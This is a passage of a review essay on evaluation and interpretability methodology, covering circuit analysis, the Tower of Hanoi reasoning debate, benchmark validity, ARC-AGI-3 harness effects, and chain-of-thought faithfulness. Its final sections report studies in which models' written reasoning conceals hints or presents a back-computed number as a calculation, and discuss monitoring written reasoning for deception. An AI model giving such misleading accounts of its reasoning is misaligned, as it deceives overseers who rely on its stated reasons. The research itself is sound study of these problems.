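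Makelov and colleagues concluded only that patching directions needs further evidence, not that it is useless. Within a few months, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covered intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that an explanation produced this way is still useful if it lets people predict and manipulate the model.

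The two groups were partly answering different questions. The patch can be used to control the three-neuron network because it reliably produces the chosen output. But it is a mistake to claim that the network stores its input in neurons 1 and 2, since ablating both has no effect. Later work has supported the worry more than the reply. Examples include the perfect matches for both exclusive-or procedures and the proof by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough alignment can match any network to any algorithm.

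### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Researchers also choose how many features a sparse autoencoder should have. In the 2025 experiments by Leask and others that Lin and Liu cite, some of a larger autoencoder's features were new, while others replaced similar features in a smaller one. If a model had one true list of concepts, we might expect the larger autoencoder to find everything the smaller one does and add some rarer concepts.

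A larger autoencoder may find new features just because the smaller one had run out of room. If the smaller one has a feature for "sum ends in 2" and the larger one keeps it and adds a feature for dates, the two are consistent. But if the larger one replaced "sum ends in 2" with separate features for 12, 22 and 32, the researcher's choice of size would determine what counts as one concept. In either case, a paper that reports how many features a model "has" should also give the size of the autoencoder.

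Even the random starting point seems to affect which features a sparse autoencoder learns. Heap and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Researchers who train only one autoencoder cannot tell which of its features would appear again if they trained another.

### From one model to others

Even if researchers have found the right mechanism in one model, other models may work differently. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no agreed basis for such generalisations. Two models can have "the same" mechanism in at least five senses:

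- Function: some part of each model does the same job.
- Development: the part appears at about the same point in training.
- Position: it is in a similar place, such as the middle layers.
- Relations: it interacts with other parts in the same way.
- Configuration: it corresponds to a similar region or structure in the weights.

Trott tested some of these on a very simple component, an attention head that looks at the token immediately before the current one. The measure was the average share of attention that each head gives to the previous token:

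R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it. If a head's three attention values in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, R is 0.8.

The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, with nine versions of each that differed only in their random seed. In almost all of them, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, when the model had seen roughly two billion tokens. They emerged somewhat earlier in the larger models. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between models of different sizes. So a researcher who found a head like this in one Pythia model could reasonably expect to find one in another, but not necessarily in the same layer.

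Trott's study was an easy case for generalising because all the models had the same basic design and training data, and attending to the previous token is useful for almost any text. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. There is much less reason to generalise about addition. Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds, and their results support a claim about that model. A model that splits numbers into separate digits, as Gemma-2 does, receives a different input and could easily have learned a different procedure.

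### Where different methods agree

The best evidence that researchers can sometimes identify a mechanism comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda and others studied such a network in 2023 to explain grokking, and concluded that it represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. The sum is 450°, which is the same angle as 90°, or 3 o'clock.

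The network cannot add angles directly, so it combines their sines and cosines using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The model then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The score is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 4 o'clock and −1 for 9 o'clock, so the correct answer scores highest. Nanda and others supported this account by studying the weights, studying the activations, and running ablations. An error in one of these methods would not normally produce the same wrong answer in the other two, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a single high score.

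Also in 2023, however, Zhong and others found that some networks trained on the same task place the numbers on circles but combine them by a different procedure, which they called the "Pizza" algorithm. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could determine which procedure it learned. Researchers can therefore be more confident about the circles than about the steps that follow. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Feucht and colleagues, have since found circular patterns in language models too.

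Induction heads are another mechanism that researchers keep finding. When a token appears for the second time, these attention heads help the model predict whatever followed it the first time. Trott notes that they appear at similar points in training and similar relative depths in models of various sizes, and that they always work together with a head that attends to the previous token.

### Benchmarks with known answers

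Researchers usually don't know a model's true circuit, so they can't tell when a method for finding it is wrong. For one part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a circuit they had specified in advance. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Each method ranked the model's connections by importance, and its score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it.

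The best method scored 0.81, against 0.44 for random rankings, so some methods recover a good part of a known circuit. But patching every connection individually, which is slow and supposedly exact, scored only 0.28, worse than random. On the ordinary GPT-2 model and the same task, the circuits from that method reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. A method that does very well on a validation metric can therefore still rank the connections badly, although the two results come from different models and so do not show that the GPT-2 circuits are wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, or that testing connections one at a time misses the effects of changing several together.

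The benchmark also includes a test that separates two hypotheses well. A model is given the statement that a box is brown, along with four colours labelled A to D, and must output the letter for brown. It might work out the position of the right answer and then look up the letter, or some part of it might already encode the letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth, and researchers patch in activations from another question where the right answer is second and has the label Q. The model should then output B, the letter of its own second option, if those activations encode the position, and Q if they encode the letter.

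Mueller and colleagues found places in the models that matched each prediction. At the best layer, the models' answers fitted the position hypothesis 96% of the time in Gemma-2 and 93% in Llama-3.1. They fitted the letter hypothesis even more often, at other places or in other combinations of neurons. The averages over all layers were lower, at 79% and 78% for position, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes a method look somewhat better than it is. Still, this is much stronger evidence for a sequence of steps than they found for carrying.

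### Controls that a paper can report

| Control | What it can rule out | In the addition study |
|---|---|---|
| Random-network baseline | The method would give the same result without any learning | Train the probe for carries on 100 copies of the model with random weights |
| Named rival hypotheses | Another mechanism predicts the same result | State what carrying, memorising, and estimating plus an exact last digit each predict |
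| Held-out predictions | The researchers fitted the explanation to the data | Choose the components using half the sums, then predict the answers after patching on the other half |
| Variation across seeds and data | The finding depends on one lucky sample or one model | Repeat the search on new samples of sums and, where possible, on models trained with other seeds |

None of these checks can replace another. A circuit can do far better than any random network even when a hundred other circuits fit the same evidence, and the wrong pathway can produce correct predictions on new sums if those sums resemble the old ones. Authors should also report which kind of random network they used. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered, while keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether training the later layers added anything.

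Comparing a result against random networks often takes little compute. Twenty random networks are enough to reach significance at the 5% level, since the lowest possible p is then 1/21, or 0.048. For large models, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests substitutes that need less compute, such as randomising only one block of layers or shuffling the labels. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses for others to test. Retraining a large model with another seed is usually too expensive, but researchers can rerun their search for a circuit on different samples as often as they like.

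If the reruns disagree, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. Suppose the researchers in the addition study searched for a circuit 100 times, each time on a new sample of sums, and found one attention head in 97 of the circuits and another in 41. A paper based on a single search would have presented both heads with equal confidence, or left the second one out.

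## What test scores can show about reasoning

A test score, like a circuit, can have several explanations. A model may fail a puzzle because it can't work out the answer, because it makes a mistake writing it down, or because the puzzle has no solution. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published puzzle scores that started a long argument about which of these explained the failures.

### The puzzles and the collapse

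In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied what they call large reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the long chain of thought. For some measurements, they added other models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. They tested the models on puzzles because questions from well-known mathematics tests may be in the training data, and because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules.

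| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
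| Blocks World | Rearrange N stacked blocks into a target order | Grows roughly in line with N |

Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one wrong move made the whole attempt a failure.

On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models scored higher on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and R1's accuracy fell from 18% at eight disks to about zero at nine.

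The reasoning models also wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size where accuracy collapsed. Then they wrote less, although most were well below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes.

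These results are measurements, but the paper's conclusions go further. The paper concludes that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and suggests that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers". Drawing those conclusions from the scores requires assuming that the models failed because they could not reason through the problems. The scores of zero are also imprecise, because a model that succeeds 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 25 times in a row.

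### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

The best-known rebuttal is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the models had run out of tokens. An earlier version assumed that a model would rewrite the complete list of moves at every step, which would exhaust the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Lawsen withdrew this assumption after commenters pointed out that the models did not do this. If a model writes each move once, at about ten tokens per move, eight disks take about 2,550 tokens and twelve take about 41,000. The solution first exceeds the limit at thirteen disks, which take about 82,000 tokens.

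Lawsen kept the conclusion but gave a different reason for it, arguing that models choose to stop early. The evidence was an output posted on Twitter in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but Apple's program also recorded where each model first made an incorrect move, and with ten disks this was typically around move 100 of 1,023. A model that had only stopped early would have left a short list of correct moves. Readers could judge the objection better if such papers counted unfinished lists and wrong moves separately.

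Lawsen was right about River Crossing. Apple had tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution. The current version of the Apple paper leaves these puzzles out. In an appendix replying to critics, Shojaee and colleagues write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, but they don't say that the removed puzzles were impossible. They fairly point out, in defence of the main result, that most models already failed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

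Other critics objected that the models had no tools. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on River Crossing. Without tools, the model failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat after its own simulation exposed a mistake in its first plan. With the same tool, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved the smaller puzzles but not that one. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy but acknowledges that there were too few trials.

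Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that writes one may only be recalling it. Their reply weakens Lawsen's claim that the programs demonstrate "intact reasoning capabilities", but it doesn't support the broader reading of Apple's results, because the experiments tested only whether a model can write 255 correct moves without help, not whether it can solve the puzzle with Python.

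### A partial replication

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks and often repeated cycles of legal moves.

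The River Crossing results changed greatly once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini solved versions with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair version requires very little planning because one actor and agent can stay in the four-seat boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, in 197 crossings. The number of pairs therefore predicts difficulty poorly, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also conclude.

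They take the Tower of Hanoi failures as a sign of "intrinsic weaknesses" in the models. Their experiment is good evidence that Gemini did not fail because it ran out of space. But an error in any of the short requests still ruined the whole attempt, so the model could have failed at eight disks even if each request was as easy as at five.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.9% of the time, regardless of the number of disks and of what it has already written. It never corrects an error. A solution with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so the chance of a perfect solution is

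P(N) = 0.999^(2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle is 60% with nine disks, 36% with ten and 13% with eleven. Its accuracy per move stays the same, but on a graph the falling success rate looks like a sudden collapse. Khan and colleagues criticised the Apple paper for not comparing its results with this kind of baseline.

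Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task a model can complete with success rate s, if its accuracy per step is p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 50% chance of completing about 693 moves without an error. At 99.99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 6,931. In the Tower of Hanoi, this tenfold increase adds only about three disks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves required.

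Accumulated errors could also explain why including the algorithm in the prompt did not help, since a model that can already follow the procedure but makes occasional errors gains little from being given it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this more directly. The researchers kept the number of disks at ten, labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless, gave the models an explicit rule for every move, and asked for only the first c moves. As c grew, accuracy fell along the curve they had predicted for small random errors.

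Shojaee and colleagues reply that random sampling of tokens did not cause the collapse. They set R1 to pick the most probable token every time, and it still failed at eight disks. This shows that the errors don't depend on random sampling, but a model can make occasional errors without any randomness. The 25 attempts also provide little more evidence than one would, because there is only one eight-disk puzzle and a model without randomness should give practically the same answer to it each time.

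### What a constant error rate leaves unexplained

Some of Apple's other findings do not fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. If its success rate was 95%, it made an error on about 0.17% of its moves. At that rate, the first error in its failed attempts with ten disks would come around move 370 on average, but Shojaee and colleagues report about move 100. With twelve disks, it sometimes failed before move 50. The model therefore seems to have been more likely to make an error on each move in the larger puzzles.

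The calculation also doesn't explain why the models wrote less as they approached the collapse, or why Claude typically made its first error around move 100 in the Tower of Hanoi but by about move 4 in River Crossing. A separate error rate for each puzzle would fit the first-error figures but leave the difference between the rates unexplained. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rarer on the web.

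Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step can fall during a task even when planning is unnecessary. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, told them which word to look up next, and asked for a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But among those that answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

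The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. The models were more likely to make errors when the record contained earlier ones, which contradicts the assumption that errors are independent. Reasoning models did not show this effect of earlier errors, so it may not explain Apple's results, but they could still complete only a limited number of steps. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

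*LEAD* (2026) found that o4-mini mostly chose a legal move in Checkers Jumping but carried it out wrongly, while in the Tower of Hanoi it mostly chose the wrong move. Careless copying therefore does not explain all the failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

Researchers could test the null model by showing a language model 1,000 correct positions from partway through a solution and asking only for the next move. If it makes about one error with eight disks and about one with twelve, the accumulation of errors is enough to explain the collapse. If it makes one error with eight disks and 20 with twelve, individual moves are harder in the larger puzzle.

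Later systems have gone much further than the models Apple tested. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution to the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves. A whole system built on language models produced that result, so it does not prove that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason. It is evidence against treating the 2025 collapse as a barrier for all systems built from such models.

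### Construct validity

Sinha and colleagues argue that execution errors "should not be misinterpreted as the inability to reason". But they define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them, so by their definition a model that can't execute a plan will fail at reasoning tasks. Shojaee and colleagues also treat following a long procedure correctly as part of reasoning. The two groups disagree partly about what "reasoning" means, and more puzzle scores can't settle that part of the disagreement.

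Psychologists have faced this problem since they began testing traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as how far a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Construct validity has several parts. A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important aspects of the ability, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they do not simply follow scores on tests of something else.

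The Tower of Hanoi might lack discriminant validity. Researchers could test this by asking each model to copy a correct list of 255 moves. If the models that copy badly also fail the puzzle, its scores may mainly measure how accurately a model writes long lists. Convergent validity would require the best models at one puzzle to be the best at the others too, and five reasoning models are too few to establish that.

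Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
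| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions authors gave, 47.8% were for ideas with no agreed definition. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes authors who merely suggested that their design better captured what users wanted. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The experts divided the papers among themselves, so most papers had only one main reviewer. For a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice, the average agreement, adjusted for chance, was only 0.52. The low rate for statistical tests is probably more reliable than the figures that depend on judging a definition.

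The review ends with eight recommendations for authors: define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, choose representative questions, explain the limits of reused data, check whether models have already seen the questions, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its creators described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning", but a model could get a problem wrong because it misread the question or made an arithmetic error. It could also get a problem right because it had seen it before, and models do score markedly lower on newly written problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want authors to be clearer when they use it to make claims about logical reasoning.

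A later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks.

### One model with two scores

High scores also need interpretation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores measure how efficiently the model plays compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), 62.7% and 99.9%, both from its own tests.

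The difference came from the harness, the software around the model that controls what information it receives and retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

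| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from runs at different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when the settings match. Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

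OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general point that a low score does not show poor reasoning if the reason for it is that the model kept losing its earlier work.

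ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with its maker's own features. Readers need to know which one a score comes from. OpenAI's sentence announcing that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9% did not mention the harness. The technology news site TNW later reported, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that many people had compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own coverage had done the same. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

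A score can also depend on components that outsiders cannot see. A commercial system may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or other programs to the language model, and a researcher who sees only the output can't tell which part of the system produced a result. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* ARC Prize showed that the harness matters by changing it while keeping the model the same. Researchers would need similar control over the other components before they could credit Astra's success to the language model alone.

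Even the 99.9% score does not show how Astra played so well. ARC Prize points to Astra's compact notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", as signs that it had built a symbolic model of each game. Like any other written reasoning, these notes need to be tested as evidence. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and it cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

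### The same standard for both claims

One well-checked success shows that a system can do a task, and Michaelov and colleagues accept even closed models as evidence for such claims. A failure shows only that the system did not do the task under the conditions tested. Saying that "the model reasons" is usually also a claim about how the system reached the answer, so it needs controls as strict as those for "the model cannot reason".

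| Control | For a claim that a model reasons | For a claim that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, fixed in advance | Name the ability and explain why the task requires it | Say whether one slip at move 200 counts as a failure to reason |
| Checks on the questions | Use new problems that the training data could not contain | Confirm that every problem has a solution and that the answer fits the output limit |
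| Main rival explanation | Recall: change the labels and rules so that a memorised solution fails | Accumulated errors: compare the scores with a constant error rate, and test single moves |
| Form of the answer | If the model wrote a program, ask it to work through some steps as well | If the model failed to list every move, ask for a program or just the next move |
| Surrounding software | Repeat the test without the extra memory and tools | Repeat the test with the memory and tools the model normally has |
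| Number of attempts | Report all attempts and settings, including the worst | Give the highest success rate that the failures still allow |
| Scope | Test other tasks that should need the same ability | Test other models before writing about language models in general |

Researchers can rarely run every control, but they can narrow their claims to match the controls they ran. Shojaee and colleagues could have written, "Without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 almost never completed the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. We did not test whether errors on individual moves explain this." OpenAI could have written, "Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserves its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the standard software."

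## What written reasoning and self-reports can show about internal processes

The text a model writes while working out an answer, such as GPT-6 Astra's notes on its games, often seems to show how the model reached that answer, which a test score can't do. Researchers test such text mainly by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the text mentions it, or by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

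### The hint test

In the first test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint such as "the answer is C" the second time. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. The score is usually the share of these changed answers where the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Some answers would have changed even without the hint, because tokens are sampled randomly. Suppose 230 answers change to the hinted one, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of those cases (26%). If asking again without the hint produces 30 such changes, the hint caused only about 200 of the 230. The reasoning could then mention the hint in as many as 60 of the 200 changes that the hint caused, or 30%.

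*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main results. In a 2023 study, Turpin and others reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

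In 2025 Chen and others at Anthropic ran the test on models trained to reason at length. They put an answer in the prompt as a hint, and the models usually adopted it, though they would often have answered differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues write that the models "almost never" admitted the hint's influence, which is a stronger claim than the figures they cite support. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

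When a model's written reasoning does not mention a hint, the omission does not show what the model did instead. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace one case, in which they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out at 0.8, which led to 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8. The written steps left out the hint and also presented an invented number as a calculated one.

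Zaman and Srivastava have since warned that counting mentions can overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues cite this warning but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

### Changing the steps

The second test measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers cut the reasoning short, delete a step or insert an error, then let the model continue from the edited text. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the part they changed.

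The two tests can disagree because one checks whether the text names a cause of the answer, and the other checks whether the text is itself a cause. Barez and colleagues describe a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. The prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that answers 32 might have reached that answer in four ways.

| What the model does | Does the text mention the hint? | Does the answer follow edits to the text? |
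|---|---|---|
| Copies the line into its last step as if it were its own sum, then reads off the answer | No | Yes |
| Settles on 32 at once, then writes that the prompt gives 32 and adds a derivation | Yes | No |
| Writes that it will use the sum in the prompt, copies it and reads off the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Settles on 32 at once, then writes an ordinary derivation | No | No |

The hint test alone would not distinguish the first model, whose answer depends on its written steps, from the last, whose answer doesn't.

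An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the edited step or may have noticed the error and corrected it. Arcuschin and others found models making such corrections without saying so. In a typical case, a model works out a triangle's third side as 16, then uses 13 for that side when adding up all three. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by editing something that the model can't work out again from the question, such as a number it was told to choose at random.

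Deleting a step can also fail to show that the model uses its result, because if the same result appears in two places in the text, deleting either one may change nothing. Experiments that remove an attention head have the same problem when backup heads take over its function.

### The case against treating the text as an explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

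- Causal relevance: the steps matter, so replacing one with its opposite would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the steps and not from something else, such as an unmentioned hint.
- Completeness: the text includes every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

The fourth condition, soundness, does not belong with the others, because a model that reasons badly and writes down exactly the steps it used would be unsound but faithful. Barez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that soundness is "not a strict requirement", but a few lines later they say that all four conditions are necessary.

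Written reasoning can fail to show how a model reached its answer in several ways, and what a reader can still conclude depends on the kind of failure. If a hint determined the answer and the text gives other reasons, the text is misleading. If the model corrected an error without saying so, the answer may be right but the written route to it is wrong. Omitting a shortcut, such as a memorised fact, makes the text incomplete but not false, and the text can still be useful once someone has checked it. An omitted shortcut is the hardest of these failures to detect, because the text can be coherent and only an examination of the model's internals would reveal the shortcut.

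To find out how often researchers rely on chain of thought as an explanation, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that mentioned it in their abstracts and ran to at least eight pages. They used GPT-4o to sort the papers into five levels based on excerpts from each. Papers at the lowest level made no claim about interpretability. Those at the fourth used chain of thought in their main method as an account of the model's internal computation, for example to diagnose its errors. Those at the fifth relied on it for safety, for example to detect deception. The fourth level contained 18.6% of the papers and the fifth contained 3.1%, for a total of 217 papers.

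The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and in work on autonomous systems, at 14 of 37. It was 3 of 13 in law and finance, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 54%. The 21.7% figure also depends on GPT-4o's judgement of excerpts. It counts papers that rely on the text being faithful, and some of them may have used models and tasks for which it was faithful enough.

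Subbarao Kambhampati's group, in a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, objects to calling the text a model writes before answering "reasoning" or "thinking". Joshi and colleagues make a similar objection to "encodes". A researcher who writes that a model "thought for 4,000 tokens" has measured the length of a text, but "thought" implies a process. "Wrote 4,000 tokens before answering" gives the same information without that implication. The neutral wording leaves open what the text does for the model, which only experiments can settle.

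### When the model needs the text

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, responded to pessimism about written reasoning in August 2025 by arguing that it can be informative even when it is unfaithful, especially on tasks too hard for a model to do without it.

Whether a hint appears in a model's written reasoning depends on how hard the hint is to use. A model can easily adopt a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything about it. But if the hint is a coded message that takes ten steps to decipher, and the model can't do those steps in its layers alone, it has to write some of them down, where a reader can see them. The same would apply to a complicated plan to deceive someone.

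Researchers can test whether a model needs written steps for a task by making it answer immediately. If its accuracy is 90% with written steps and 4% without, it needs to write something. It might not need those particular words, because every extra token gives the model more computation. A second control would replace the steps with meaningless text of the same length. If accuracy falls to 4% again, the content of the steps matters.

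The two sides have mostly tested different things. Chen's results cover hints that a model can use without mentioning them, and show that a reader can't assume the text lists every influence on an answer. They provide little evidence about whether a model could carry out a long plan without leaving traces in the text. Evidence from hard tasks addresses long plans, but it doesn't justify reading a short answer's stated reasons as the real ones. Even on a hard task, a model could write down every step of a calculation and leave out why it chose one goal over another.

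The practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Monitoring for signs of an attack requires only some trace of it in the text, but a doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug needs the text to include every important reason. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chain of thought for monitoring and communication. They ask authors who claim that it gives a model's important reasons to test its faithfulness and report the result beside the claim.

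### Self-reports and causal bypassing

Researchers can also ask a model directly about its internal state. Such reports can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 shows. Even a correct report is not enough to show introspection. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training included that fact.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, sets four requirements for counting a model's self-report as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning the state it describes causes it. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also register the state before describing it, not just put it into words, as when an impulse to say "love" comes out as a report about love.

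Lindsey tested this with concept injection. For example, he got a pattern for "all caps" by subtracting the model's activations for lower-case text from its activations for the same kind of text in capitals. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, a later post that re-examines the experiment in other models.

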